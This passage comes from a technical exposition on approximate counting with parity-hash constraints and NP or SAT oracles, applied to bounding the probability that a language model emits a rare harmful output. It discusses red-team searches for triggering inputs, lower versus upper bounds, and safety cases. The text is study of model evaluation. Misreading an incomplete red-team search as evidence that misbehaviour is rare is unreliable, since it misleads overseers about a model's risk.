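The algorithm can also drop the copies and count survivors more carefully. With 300 expected survivors, the standard deviation is at most about 17, and by Chebyshev's inequality the number is within 10% of 300 at least two thirds of the time. Multiplying the number found by 2^k then estimates N directly. The algorithm has to list roughly 300 survivors, which it can do by repeatedly asking for one that is not yet on the list. *Randomness and Counting* notes that the work needed for such a test grows with the size of the threshold itself, not with its number of digits, so the threshold has to stay small. Most practical counters use this method because SAT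 solvers handle longer lists more easily than larger circuits.

### How many questions

With 15 copies, the circuit in the example has 600 input bits and 2^150 satisfying inputs. If the algorithm tries each k in turn, with 125 questions for each, the majority changes near k = 151, after almost 19,000 questions. Binary search needs far fewer. It keeps a lower k where the majority was "yes" and an upper k where it was "no", tests the midpoint, and replaces the end that has the same answer as the midpoint. The lower end can start at 0, because the unconstrained circuit has already produced a "yes". The upper end can start at 600, where the expected number of survivors is at most 1, so no questions are needed there.

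After at most ten tests, the two ends are adjacent. The upper one serves as K, because the argument above used only a "no" at K and a "yes" at K − 1. The search uses at most 10 × 125 questions plus the initial one, or 1,251. Each test has a probability below 0.1% of giving a misleading result, so the procedure fails with probability below 1%. In the example, the search tests 300, where a survivor is practically impossible, and then 150, where the expected number of survivors is 1. It ends with K at 150, 151 or 152. The fifteenth roots are 978, 1,024 and 1,072, and the estimates of p lie between 8.9 × 10^-10 and 9.8 × 10^-10.

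Random sampling would take 1.1 × 10^11 runs of the model for a relative standard error of 10%. Matching the guarantee just given, an error of at most 10% with 99% probability, would take about 7 × 10^11 runs. For an error of 1%, sampling would take a hundred times as many runs. For the same 1% error, the oracle method would use 140 copies, which makes each circuit about nine times as large but raises the number of questions only to about 1,700.

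The number of questions also grows slowly with m. The four-layer transformer of the previous section needed 2,112 coins and 2.2 × 10^11 gates in 8-bit arithmetic, so fifteen copies need 31,680 coins and 3.3 × 10^12 gates. Binary search over a range of 31,680 takes 15 tests, or about 2,000 questions. For a probability of 10^-9, K is near 31,200. That many constraints, on 15,840 bits each, add a total of about 5 × 10^8 XOR gates, less than a thousandth of the circuit. These figures count each question as one step, as in the theorem.

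These steps prove the approximate counting theorem (also known as the BPP^NP theorem) from the first section. The probability p affects only the k at which the answers change, so 1/p does not appear in the running time.

### Who proved what

*Beyond NP*, Fortnow's 2005 retrospective on Larry Stockmeyer's work, traces the interest in approximation to a 1979 result by Leslie Valiant. Valiant defined #P and showed that computing the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones, a quantity similar to the determinant, is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula. Researchers then hoped at least to approximate the permanent, and Stockmeyer asked more broadly how hard it is to approximate any function in #P.

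Michael Sipser introduced the random filter. His paper *A Complexity Theoretic Approach to Randomness* (1983) used hash functions to show that BPP lies inside the polynomial hierarchy. Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank (1998) credit him with the technique in *Uniform Generation of NP-witnesses using an NP-oracle*. Stockmeyer (1983) applied Sipser's idea to counting in *The Complexity of Approximate Counting*, presented at the same conference as Sipser's paper. A journal article, *On Approximation Algorithms for #P*, followed in 1985.

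Unlike the modern form, the first part of Stockmeyer's theorem, as Fortnow states it, gives a deterministic algorithm but needs a stronger oracle, one that answers "there is … such that for every …" questions. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and approximates any #P function within a factor of 1 + 1/p, where p is any chosen polynomial in the input length. It can ask the oracle whether there is a list of k hash functions, each with 2^k possible values, such that for every triggering string at least one function on the list gives it a value that no other triggering string has. Each function can single out at most 2^k strings, so a "yes" proves that N is at most k × 2^k. When N is well below 2^k, a suitable list exists. The algorithm never errs, because the oracle's search replaces the random draw of hash functions.

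The second part of the theorem, as Fortnow states it, is the modern form, in which a randomized algorithm needs only an NP oracle. The blog post *Stockmeyer's Approximate Counting Method* (2009) also credits Stockmeyer with this version, but Traxler attributes the use of the weaker oracle to a later result on random hash functions. Bellare and colleagues report that Mark Jerrum, Valiant and Vijay Vazirani used an NP oracle to obtain almost uniform random solutions by reducing the task to approximate counting. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani's paper appeared in 1986, so the modern form was in use by 1986 at the latest. The proof that textbooks now give came later, and Trevisan attributes his presentation to lecture notes by Oded Goldreich.

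It is unclear whether an algorithm with only an NP oracle needs the random bits. For any fixed list of constraints, someone could design a circuit whose triggering strings all violate the first constraint, so the oracle would answer "no" however large N is. Stockmeyer also constructed a relativized world, an imagined setting where every algorithm has access to some extra oracle, in which deterministic approximation of all #P functions is impossible. However, Fortnow cites work by Ronen Shaltiel and Christopher Umans that removes the randomness from approximate counting under assumptions that complexity theorists consider reasonable.

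### Why exact counting is harder

More copies always give a better estimate, but they do not give an exact count in polynomial time. The method needs about 2,800 copies to tell N = 1,024 from N = 1,025, because the counts differ by less than 0.1%. The number of copies needed for an exact count grows in proportion to N, which was about 2^2082 for the transformer.

Toda's theorem, published by Seinosuke Toda in 1991, gives a reason to think that no other efficient method with an NP oracle closes this gap. Under the theorem, an oracle for exact counts could answer every question in the polynomial hierarchy. The first step of the proof uses the same kind of random filter as approximate counting. It tests whether a formula has a solution by adding a random number of parity constraints. If the formula has no solutions, the number that survive is 0, which is even. If it has some, there is a reasonable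 chance that exactly one survives, which makes the number odd. *Randomness and Counting* puts that chance above 1/8 when the number of constraints is right, and having to guess that number lowers the chance by a factor of about m. With enough repetitions, an oracle that reports whether a count is odd or even can therefore replace an NP oracle.

Toda extended this replacement to every level of the hierarchy, then showed that an exact count can also replace the odd-or-even oracle. The proof depends on the last binary digit of the count. One more triggering string changes that digit but has no noticeable effect on an estimate with 10% error.

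*The Power of the Middle Bit of a #P Function*, by Green, Köbler and colleagues, shows that the middle binary digit of a count is as computationally powerful as any other digit. For an input of length n, the roughly log n digits at either end appear to be weaker. An approximate count with relative error 1/n supplies about log n leading digits, so it gives information only about digits that appear weaker.

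Trevisan places approximate counting in the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, because the proof that BPP lies in the second level still works when the algorithm has an NP oracle. If an exact count could be computed from an approximate one, the third level would contain all the higher levels.

If P = NP, meaning that every NP question has a polynomial-time algorithm, an ordinary program could replace the NP oracle, and approximate counting would take polynomial time. It would not need randomness, because an ordinary program could also replace the stronger oracle used by Stockmeyer's deterministic algorithm. Nobody has shown that exact counting would become easy too. Toda's theorem does not settle this, because it only establishes that exact counting is at least as hard as the polynomial hierarchy, and P = NP would put the whole hierarchy in P.

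## How counting and sampling reduce to each other

An estimate of p doesn't provide an example of the rare output, and a successful search may find only a very untypical one. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani (1986) showed in *Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution* that, for a large class of problems, an efficient method for approximately counting solutions yields an efficient method for drawing them almost uniformly at random, and vice versa. If the solutions are triggering coin strings, uniform draws produce triggering inputs in the same proportions as the input distribution D does.

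### Fixing one bit at a time

Both reductions need a problem to be self-reducible, meaning that fixing one bit of the solution leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. For counting, *Lecture 11* (Rubinfeld and Dour, 2026) states the condition as being able to solve smaller subproblems and combine their answers into the full count in polynomial time.

Circuits have this property because fixing the first input of f to 0 or 1 gives a circuit on the other m − 1 bits with no more gates than f. Every triggering string begins with 0 or 1, so N = N_0 + N_1, where N_b is the number of triggering strings that begin with b. Repeating the split produces a binary tree with N at the root and the output of f on one complete string at each leaf. In a language model with 64 coins per input token, fixing the first 64 coins fixes the first token. The fraction of settings of the remaining coins that trigger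 the rare output is then the probability of that output given the first token.

Some problems lack this property. The nodes of every planar graph, a network that one can draw without crossing lines, can be coloured with four colours so that neighbours differ. But if every original node already has an extra neighbour with colour 4, these nodes can use only the other three colours, and deciding whether such a colouring exists is NP-hard.

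For example, the circuit that outputs 1 when at least three of its four input bits are 1 has five triggering strings, 0111, 1011, 1101, 1110 and 1111, so N = 5 and p = 5/16. The table shows one path through its tree.

| Prefix | Triggering strings with this prefix | Share of these whose next bit is 1 | Chance that a random completion triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 4/5 | 5/16 |
| 1 | 4 | 3/4 | 4/8 |
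| 11 | 3 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 111 | 2 | 1/2 | 2/2 |

### From counts to samples

With exact counts, an algorithm can draw a uniformly random triggering string one bit at a time, choosing each bit with probability proportional to the number of triggering strings that remain after that choice. In the example, the first bit is 1 with probability 4/5. The algorithm draws 1101 with probability 4/5 × 3/4 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/5, and 0111 with probability 1/5 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1/5. The intermediate counts always cancel and leave 1/N. The algorithm never chooses a bit that leaves no triggering strings, because that choice has probability 0.

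An NP oracle's yes-or-no answers are enough to avoid dead ends but not to make the draws uniform. If the algorithm flips a fair coin whenever both branches contain a triggering string, it finds 0111 half the time, 1011 a quarter of the time, 1101 an eighth of the time, and the other two a sixteenth of the time each. Strings with few triggering neighbours in the tree come up more often, regardless of their probability under D.

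If each count has a relative error of at most η, the probability of each choice is off by a factor of at most (1 + η)/(1 − η), and over m choices the error can grow to the mth power of that factor. Suppose the counter returns 5 instead of 4 for the strings that begin with 1 and is otherwise correct. The algorithm then builds 0111 with probability 1/6 and each of the other four strings with probability 5/24.

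Rejection removes this bias. After building a string r, the algorithm multiplies the fractions it used to get q(r), the probability of building r. It keeps r with probability 1/(B × q(r)), for some fixed number B, and otherwise starts again. Each attempt therefore outputs any given triggering string with the same probability, q(r)/(B × q(r)) = 1/B. With B = 6 in the example, the algorithm always keeps 0111 and keeps each of the others with probability 4/5. Each attempt then has a 1/6 chance of outputting any given triggering string and a 1/6 chance of producing nothing.

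B must be at least 1/q(r) for every triggering string r, or some acceptance probabilities would exceed 1. Vigoda (2006), in *Relationship between Counting and Sampling*, sets B slightly above the estimate of N, which allows for the error of one count but not for the errors of m choices. Multiplying B by an additional factor, about 1.5 if η is 1/(5m), fixes this, and for large m the algorithm keeps at least about two strings in three. *Randomness and Counting* uses the same η but builds the rejection into every step. It raises the estimates for short prefixes slightly, so that the estimates for a prefix's two extensions never add up to more than the estimate for the prefix itself. At each step, it stops without output with the leftover probability.

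The counts therefore need only moderate accuracy, since any remaining error affects how often the algorithm succeeds but not the uniformity of its output. The output can still deviate slightly from uniform because a randomized counter has a small chance of missing its accuracy guarantee, but this chance falls exponentially as the counter repeats its queries. A deterministic counter removes this deviation. *Perfect sampling from rapidly mixing Markov chains* (2024) credits Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani with this conversion of deterministic approximate counters into samplers.

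For the four-layer transformer with m = 2,112, η is about 1/10,560. With the copying method from the previous section, each count would need about 14,600 copies of the circuit, or 3 × 10^15 gates in 8-bit arithmetic, and one sample would need more than 4,000 such counts. The theorem guarantees that the total is polynomial, but it is still far too large for any solver.

### From samples to counts

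The converse reduction writes N as a product of ratios. Let S_1 be the share of triggering strings that have some chosen first bit, S_2 the share of those that also have a chosen second bit, and so on to S_m. Only one string is left at the end, so

N = 1/(S_1 × S_2 × … × S_m).

In the example, the shares along the path to 1111 are 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2. Their product is 1/5, so N = 5.

To estimate S_1, the algorithm draws triggering strings from the sampler and counts how many begin with 1. It then fixes the more common bit, runs the sampler on the resulting smaller circuit, and estimates S_2 in the same way. The sampler must work on these restricted circuits, since after a few dozen bits hardly any samples from the original circuit would match the chosen prefix. This is why self-reducibility is necessary.

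Choosing the more common bit keeps every share at or above 1/2. The rarer bit's share could be so small that estimating it would take an enormous sample, and a share of 0 would make the formula meaningless. When the two bits are nearly equally common, errors in the estimates may lead the algorithm to choose the rarer one, but this does no harm because both shares are then close to 1/2.

With s samples, the estimate of a share S has relative variance (1 − S)/(S × s), which is at most 1/s when S is at least 1/2. When m independent estimates with small errors are multiplied, their relative variances approximately add, so the product has relative variance at most about m/s. Taking s = 100m samples per share, or 100m² in all, is therefore enough for a relative standard error of about 10%. Vigoda credits Martin Dyer and Alan Frieze with analysing the whole product at once. Bounding the error of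 each share separately would require on the order of m³ samples.

For the four-bit circuit, the shares contribute 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 to the sum, which is about 2.1, so about 200 samples per share, or 800 in total, give a relative standard error of 10%. Plain random sampling would need only about 220 samples, since p is not small. For the transformer, the product method takes at most about 4.5 × 10^8 samples, whether p is 10^-9 or 10^-100.

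The algorithm can stop before it reaches the end of the string. The last column of the table shows that the chance of a random completion triggering rises along the path. Each step multiplies this chance by twice the share, and the share is at least 1/2. Once the chance is above, for example, 1/10, ordinary random sampling can estimate it, and dividing that estimate by the product of the factors so far gives an estimate of p. Because no step can more than double the chance, getting from 10^-9 to 1/10 takes at least 27 bits. Multilevel splitting, which researchers have tried on language models, also breaks a tiny probability into a product of moderate ones.

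A sampler that is only nearly uniform causes errors that more samples cannot remove. Its deviation from uniform is usually measured by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the sampler and the uniform distribution give to any set of strings. A distance of 0.01 can shift each share by 0.01, which is 2% of a share of 1/2. If all 2,112 shares were off by 2% in the same direction, the estimate of N would be off by a factor of 1.02^2112, or about 10^18. To keep the final relative error within ε, Vigoda limits the distance to ε/(12m), which is about 4 × 10^-6 for the transformer and a 10% error.

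This reduction is useful when sampling is easy but exact counting is hard. Rubinfeld and Dour apply it to formulas in disjunctive normal form, which are ORs of ANDs. Counting the solutions of such a formula exactly is #P-complete, but drawing a uniformly random solution is easy. The sampler picks an AND term with probability proportional to the number of assignments that satisfy it, picks a random assignment among those, and keeps it with probability 1/c, where c is the number of terms the assignment satisfies. If a red team has a list of patterns and every input that matches one of them is triggering, the matching inputs are the solutions of such a formula. Their total probability is then easy to estimate and is a lower bound on p.

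The reduction also settled the question about the permanent that motivated much of the early work on approximate counting. The permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones equals the number of perfect matchings in a graph, which are ways of pairing every node on one side with a node on the other. In 2004, Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda, in *A Polynomial-Time Approximation Algorithm for the Permanent of a Matrix*, gave a random walk that draws perfect matchings almost uniformly. The walk also visits incomplete matchings, which can vastly outnumber the perfect ones, so the algorithm assigns weights that keep the perfect ones from becoming too rare. The resulting estimate needs no oracle and takes polynomial time, growing roughly as the tenth power of the matrix size.

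### Crude counts and perfect samples

The sampling algorithm above requires counts with a relative error near 1/(5m), but much cruder counts suffice in principle. Sinclair and Jerrum (1989), in *Approximate counting, uniform generation and rapidly mixing Markov chains*, showed that if a self-reducible problem has a polynomial-time counter that is off by at most a polynomial factor, it also has one for any desired relative error. Their method is a random walk on the tree of prefixes. Each edge is weighted by the estimated count of its lower node, and the walk chooses among the edges at its current node with probability proportional to their weights. The counts at the leaves are exactly 1, so in the long run the walk spends the same amount of time at every triggering string. The crude counts higher up distort the time spent there by only a polynomial factor, so the walk still reaches the leaves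 often. The product of shares estimated from its samples then gives an accurate count.

For circuits, the copying method is a simpler way to reach the same result. Suppose a counter is off by a factor of up to s² on circuits with s gates, which is about 5 × 10^22 for the 8-bit transformer. Applying the counter to about 690 copies of the circuit and taking the 690th root of its estimate reduces the error to 10%, because the error factor grows only as the square of the number of copies, while the root shrinks it much faster.

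In the worst case, an order-of-magnitude estimate is at most polynomially easier to compute than a precise one. The argument assumes that the crude counter works on every circuit, including one that accepts only if 690 copies of a transformer all trigger on independent inputs. For p = 10^-9, that event has probability 10^-6210. A method that gives rough estimates only for single, naturally trained networks does not meet this condition, so using copies may not improve its accuracy at all.

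The samples can be perfectly uniform even though the counts are approximate. To draw exactly uniform solutions, Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani needed the stronger oracle that Stockmeyer's deterministic counter uses. Bellare and colleagues did so with an NP oracle and no counter. Their procedure hashes all strings into cells and raises the number of cells until the oracle confirms that every cell contains fewer than 2m² triggering strings. Then it picks a random cell, uses the oracle to list the triggering strings in it, and picks a random number between 1 and 2m². It outputs the string at that position in the list, or reports failure if there is none.

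In the four-bit example, the parity of the first two bits could split the strings into two cells. The odd cell contains the triggering strings 0111 and 1011, and the even cell contains the other three. With four slots per cell, the procedure outputs each triggering string with probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, regardless of how many share its cell. It therefore outputs one of the five with probability 5/8 and fails with probability 3/8. In general, Bellare and colleagues prove that each attempt succeeds with probability at least 0.2, so a few dozen attempts almost always produce a sample.

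The procedure takes too much computation in practice. It needs hash functions that make any m strings behave independently, whereas parity constraints do this for any two. *Approximate Model Counting* reports that using the procedure for counting did not scale beyond 20 variables, mainly because such hash functions are hard to invert. For the transformer, checking whether a cell contains 2m² triggering strings would require a query with almost nine million copies of the circuit. Samplers that work on larger formulas already contain an approximate counter, so there is little point in using them to count.

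### The ideal distribution for estimating a rare output

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution Q that makes the rare event common. To correct for the change, it counts each sampled input x as its weight, D(x)/Q(x), if x triggers the event and as 0 otherwise. The average of these numbers equals p in expectation if Q gives every triggering input a positive probability.

The ideal choice for Q is D conditioned on the rare event. It gives probability 0 to all other inputs and D(x)/p to each triggering input, so every sample has the weight

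D(x) / (D(x)/p) = p.

A single sample from the ideal distribution would give p exactly. In the example, this distribution gives each triggering string probability 1/5 instead of 1/16, so the weight is (1/16)/(1/5) = 5/16. But computing the weight requires the value 1/5, which is 1/N. The constant that makes the ideal distribution add up to 1 is p itself, so finding it is the original estimation problem.

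This is also why uniform samples of triggering inputs are not enough to estimate p. Repeated strings among the samples could be used to estimate N, but repeats only become likely after about √N draws, which is about 2^1041 for the transformer with p = 10^-9. The product of shares avoids needing that many draws only because it can call the sampler again on each restricted circuit.

Importance sampling works well even when Q only approximates the ideal distribution, provided one can compute Q(x). The faulty counter described earlier reported 5 instead of 4 for the strings that begin with 1. Without rejection, the algorithm using this counter builds 0111 with probability 1/6, which gives a weight of 0.375, and each other string with probability 5/24, which gives a weight of 0.3. The average weight is 0.375 × 1/6 + 0.3 × 5/6 = 0.3125, which is exactly 5/16. One sample has a relative standard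 error of 9%. Even if half of all draws from Q did not trigger the rare output and the rest followed the ideal distribution, 100 draws would give a relative standard error of 10%, however small p is.

Missing part of the triggering set is much more harmful. Suppose a red team knows only the triggering strings that begin with 11 and draws uniformly from those three. Every sample has the same weight, (1/16)/(1/3) = 3/16, but the estimate is 40% too low. Nothing in the sample indicates that 0111 and 1011 are also triggering strings. A team that knows only one triggering coin string can conclude that p is at least 2^-m, which for the transformer is about 10^-636. For a useful estimate, it also has to know how the other triggering strings are distributed.

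The reduction from counting to sampling also limits estimators that never search for examples. Suppose a program could estimate p with a relative error below 1 for any model and any input distribution. It could then tell whether p is 0. Fixing the first few coins only changes the input distribution, so the program could replace the oracle in the bit-by-bit search from the first section and find a triggering string after at most m + 1 estimates. If triggering inputs are hard to find, any fast estimator must therefore have a relative error of at least 1 for some of these restricted distributions, though it may still be accurate for D itself.

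## What wrong answers from the oracle do to the estimate

When a red team or a SAT solver with a time limit replaces the NP oracle, its "yes" answers can still be trusted if each comes with a triggering string. A "no" answer cannot be checked unless the solver also supplies a refutation, which is a proof that no triggering string satisfies the constraints. An unreliable search therefore still gives valid lower bounds on p, but not upper bounds.

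### Checking a "yes"

To check a "yes" at level k (with k parity constraints attached), one runs f on the coin string and computes k parities. For the four-layer transformer, this requires one forward pass and at most about 2,000 parity computations. The check doesn't depend on how the search found the string.

If an oracle answered "yes" without giving a string, the bit-by-bit search from the first section could recover one with at most m more questions, and a false "yes" would lead to a string that fails the check. SAT solvers return the whole string at once, so a "yes" can be checked without more questions. *Approximate Model Counting* proves that having the string doesn't reduce the number of questions that approximate counting needs, which is on the order of log m in either case.

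*Randomness and Counting* classifies this kind of failure as one-sided error, in which an algorithm never outputs a wrong solution but may wrongly report that none exists.

### Lower bounds from any search

Suppose that N is at most 2^(k−1). By the earlier bound of N/2^k, the chance that any triggering string survives k constraints is then at most 1/2. No search can find a string that doesn't exist, so the chance of a checked "yes" is also at most 1/2, however good or bad the search is. With independently drawn constraints each time, the chance of ten checked "yes" answers in a row is at most

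2^-10 = 1/1,024.

Ten such answers therefore show that N > 2^(k−1), and so p > 2^(k−1)/2^m, with confidence above 99.9%.

A red team that finds ten triggering strings without any constraints has shown only that N is at least 10. If each string also had to satisfy 30 random constraints, the same ten strings would show that N is above 500 million. The search may use any method, including what it learned in earlier rounds, but the tester has to draw fresh constraints for each round and count every round, including the failures. If the team ran 10,000 rounds and reported only the ten successes, those strings would not show that N is above 500 million.

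The tester usually doesn't know the right k in advance and tries several. *Probabilistic Model Counting with Short XORs* (Achlioptas and Theodoropoulos, 2017) allows for this by adding up the error probabilities of all levels. At the lowest level where the bound would be false, the chance of ten "yes" answers is at most 2^-10. One level higher it is at most 4^-10, then 8^-10, and so on. The total is at most 1/1,023, whereas an error of 1/1,024 at each of 2,112 levels would add up to more than 1. The tester can therefore try every level once and keep the best bound with almost no loss of confidence.

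The bound is somewhat too low even when the search is perfect. In the running example, with m = 40 and N = 1,024, eight constraints leave four survivors on average. If strings survived independently, ten "yes" answers in a row would occur 83% of the time and would show only that N is above 128, an eighth of the true value. With fifteen copies of the circuit, the factor of 8 applies to N^15, so the bound on N is too low by a factor of only about 1.15. But the search then has to find fifteen triggering strings that jointly satisfy the constraints, which may be much harder.

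This derivation uses only the fact that each string survives with probability 2^-k, which is true whichever bits the constraints cover. Lower bounds therefore remain valid if each constraint covers five bits instead of half of them, and short constraints are much easier for SAT solvers. Achlioptas and Theodoropoulos discuss this under the heading "Lower Bounds are Easy".

### An untrusted prover

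In complexity theory, this argument is best known as a way to get reliable information from someone who may be lying. Goldwasser and Sipser (1986), in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, studied conversations between a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier with limited power who can toss coins. Their set lower bound protocol lets the prover convince the verifier that a set is large, provided that the prover can certify each member. UIC's *Lecture 20* (2025) describes it in three steps:

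1. The verifier picks a random hash function and a random target value, and sends both to the prover.
2. The prover replies with a member of the set that hashes to the target, along with a certificate of its membership.
3. The verifier accepts if the hash value and the certificate are both correct.

For triggering strings, the hash function consists of k parities, the target specifies which of them must be even, and the string itself is the certificate because the verifier can check it by running f.

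Suppose the prover claims that N is at least 2^(k−1). Assume that N is either at least 2^(k−1) or at most 2^(k−2). If N is at most 2^(k−2), some triggering string hashes to the target with probability at most 1/4, so the verifier accepts with at most this probability, whatever the prover does. If the claim is true, consider 2^(k−1) of the triggering strings. The expected number that hash to the target is 1/2, and the probability that two or more do is at most 1/8, so the prover can answer with probability at least 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8. By repeating the exchange, the verifier can distinguish the two cases as reliably as desired.

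The lecture uses the protocol to prove that two graphs are different, meaning that no relabelling of the nodes turns one into the other. Nobody knows a short proof of this that works for all graphs. But the set of all relabelled copies of either graph is twice as large when the graphs are different as when they are the same (after an adjustment for symmetric graphs), so the prover can show that no such relabelling exists by proving a lower bound on the size of this set. This method doesn't carry over to rare outputs, because the set of triggering strings is small when the model is safe.

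In an AI evaluation, an outside critic could act as the prover and claim that a model misbehaves more often than its developer says. The evaluator would draw the constraints, and the critic would return strings that trigger the misbehaviour without revealing the attack method. A developer couldn't use the protocol to show that misbehaviour is rare.

### Lower bounds with a SAT solver

MBound, from *Model Counting* (Gomes, Sabharwal and Selman, 2006), applies the same argument. It adds k random parity constraints to a formula, runs a SAT solver, and repeats this t times. If clearly more than half of the runs find a solution, it reports a lower bound. If clearly fewer than half do, it reports an upper bound, and otherwise it reports failure. When all t runs find a solution, the count exceeds 2^(k−a) with confidence 1 − 2^(−at), where the user chooses a ≥ 1. Ten runs with a = 1 give the 99.9%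 confidence above.

Gomes and colleagues state their lower bound for an arbitrary SAT solver. Since the proof never relies on an answer of "no", the bound also holds for incomplete solvers, which search for solutions but cannot prove that there are none.

One test concerned ways to colour every connection among 23 points red or blue so that no four points are joined entirely in red and no five entirely in blue. With 65 constraints of four or five variables each, all seven runs found a colouring. This gave a lower bound of 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, on the number of colourings, with 99% confidence in under two hours. An exact counter had listed about 194,000 colourings after 12 hours. In another test, the solver found no solution in about 12 hours. Adding 27 constraints narrowed the search, and the solver then found one. On four problems with known counts, the lower bounds were 5 to 24 times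 below the true counts.

Lower bounds can also use samples of unknown quality. SampleCount, which Gomes, Hoffmann and colleagues describe in *From Sampling to Model Counting*, fixes variables to random values one at a time, counts the remaining solutions, and doubles that count once for each fixed variable. The result equals the true count on average, whichever variables the method picks. SampleCount uses the samples only to look for variables that are true in about half of the solutions, so poor samples weaken the bound but don't make it false.

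### Upper bounds need true "no" answers

If N is at least 2^(k+1), then k constraints leave two or more survivors on average, and the chance that none survive is at most 1/3. Ten correct "no" answers in a row would then have probability at most 3^-10, or about 0.002%, so we can conclude that N < 2^(k+1) with confidence above 99.99%.

This conclusion depends on all ten "no" answers being true. A program that always answers "no" would produce ten in a row at k = 0 and so appear to show that N is below 2 for every circuit. Repetition protects against unlucky constraints, but not against a search that fails every time for the same reason. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (Li, Jiang and Xue, 2026), which uses parity constraints to plan improvements to road networks, gives the same lower bound of 5/9 on the counting test's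 success probability whether the count is four times above 2^k or four times below it. This symmetry depends on the assumption that the solver's answers are always correct.

The constraints also have to mix the bits well. A filter that only fixes some bits to random values can remove every triggering string in most draws, so even ten correct "no" answers may give a false upper bound. Achlioptas and Theodoropoulos compare such filters to a lottery with a respectable average win in which nearly every ticket wins nothing. Short parity constraints can cause the same problem, but *Closing the Gap Between Short and Long XORs for Model Counting* (Zhao, Chaturapruek and colleagues, 2015) derives upper bounds that hold for constraints of any length.

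The counters built by 2013 were similarly lopsided. In *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter*, Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2013) compared their tool, ApproxMC, with the best existing programs that guarantee a bound on one side. Several programs were available for lower bounds, including MBound and SampleCount, but they used only one for upper bounds. ApproxMC improved on the upper bounds by more than on the lower bounds.

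### What an incomplete search estimates

Occasional random failures do little harm. Suppose a search misses an existing survivor one time in ten, independently of everything else. At a level with two expected survivors, the lower bound on the chance of a "yes" falls from 2/3 to 0.6. The majority answer is still "yes", but reaching the same confidence takes about 350 questions per level instead of 125.

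Systematic failures are more serious. Suppose a search can reach only a subset A of the triggering strings, and finds a survivor exactly when one of the survivors is in A. It then gives the same answers as a perfect oracle for a circuit triggered only by the strings in A, so the algorithm estimates the size of A. If the search reaches 1% of the triggering strings, the estimate of p is about 100 times too small. In the running example, a search that can reach only 10 of the 1,024 strings gives an estimate near 9 × 10^-12, although p is 9.3 × 10^-10.

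Asking more questions doesn't correct this error, and neither does adding copies of the circuit. Fifteen copies have |A|^15 reachable solutions, and the fifteenth root of that is again |A|, so the extra work only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The answers don't reveal the error, because a smaller triggering set would produce exactly the same ones. The estimate still works as a lower bound.

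The parity constraints may shrink the set that a search can reach. A red team often improves a prompt one word at a time. In the transformer example, replacing a token changes some of its 64 coins, which flips each long parity with probability 1/2, so every edit breaks about half of the constraints that the prompt satisfied. A search that works well without constraints may fail once there are a few dozen of them, and the number of constraints at which the answers change then depends on the search and not on N. If the search can never satisfy more than 100 constraints, the estimate of p for the transformer is at most about 10^-606, whether the true value is 10^-9 or 10^-3. That is a valid lower bound, but if p is 10^-3, a few thousand random samples would give a far better estimate.

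### Timeouts

A solver that reaches its time limit has answered neither "yes" nor "no". *Randomness and Counting* treats "don't know" as a separate output that is never wrong. A counter can keep its guarantees by assuming the least favourable answer for each timeout, which is "no" for a lower bound and "yes" for an upper bound.

Suppose that 20 rounds at level k produce 5 checked strings, 12 refutations and 3 timeouts. If N were at most 2^(k−4), each round would have at most a 1/16 chance of a "yes", and 5 or more would occur less than 1% of the time. If N were at least 2^(k+2), each round would have at most a 1/5 chance of a true "no", and 12 or more would occur about once in 10,000 times. So N lies between 2^(k−4) and 2^(k+2) with about 99% confidence, whatever the right answers were in the three rounds that timed out. If all 15 rounds without a "yes" had timed out, the lower bound would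 be the same but there would be no upper bound.

A partly finished search can still contribute to a lower bound. Achlioptas and Theodoropoulos look for up to four survivors in each round and conclude that N is at least 2^k if the average number found is 2 or more. For a 0.1% chance of error, this takes 56 rounds. If the solver runs out of time after finding two survivors, the round counts as two, and if it has found none, the round counts as zero. This is safe because undercounting survivors can only lower the average. When the average is below 2, the output is "Don't know" rather than an upper bound.

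Redrawing the constraints after a timeout is riskier, because whether the solver finishes may depend on whether a survivor exists. Suppose a solver finds survivors quickly but never finishes proving that none exists. With N = 1,024 and 20 constraints, a survivor exists about once in a thousand draws. If the counter discards every timeout and draws again, it eventually collects ten answers, all "yes", and reports that N is above 524,000, so even its lower bound is false.

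ApproxMC redrew its constraints at the same level whenever a solver call exceeded 2,500 seconds, a step the published proof doesn't cover. Its counts were still within the promised factor of 1.75 on all 95 problems for which Chakraborty and colleagues had exact counts, and the overall error was about 4%. Those problems were probably among the easier ones, because an exact counter had finished on them.

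### The bound that a safety case needs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the agreed limit on the probability p of a rare output is 10^-9, a lower bound on p above 10^-9 shows that the model fails the requirement, and even a crude search can establish such a bound. A lower bound below the limit, or no bound at all, doesn't show that the model passes. A developer who reported the estimate from an incomplete search as if it were p would also benefit from a worse search, because the estimate shrinks as the search misses more.

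To show that the model passes, the developer needs an upper bound on p, which requires true "no" answers. For the transformer with m = 2,112, these answers would have to come at a level of 2,081 constraints, since N < 2^2082 gives p < 2^-30, just below 10^-9. That many constraints leave about 2^31 coin strings, or two billion. A computer can list them by solving linear equations, so running the model on all of them would be a valid refutation. Ten such refutations would take about 2 × 10^10 runs. Random sampling gives the same confidence after about half as many runs without a triggering input.

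Refutations are useful only if a solver can complete them without checking the strings one by one. For a limit of 10^-100, each refutation would have to rule out about 2^334 strings, too many to list. SAT solvers can sometimes prove statements about sets that large, and they can output the proof for a separate program to check. Adversarial search produces no such proofs, so no number of failed searches for a triggering input can establish the upper bound.

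## SAT solvers as the oracle

SAT solvers can supply both the triggering strings that prove lower bounds and the refutations that upper bounds need. Researchers were slow to use them for counting, partly because Stockmeyer's algorithm calls the oracle very often and on very large formulas. According to the survey chapter *Approximate Model Counting*, until about 2006 most of the field believed a counter could handle large formulas only by weakening or giving up its guarantees. MBound, the 2006 method described in the previous section, was early evidence against this view. Its best-known successor is ApproxMC, which Chakraborty and colleagues published in 2013 and which has since gone through several versions.

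### How ApproxMC counts

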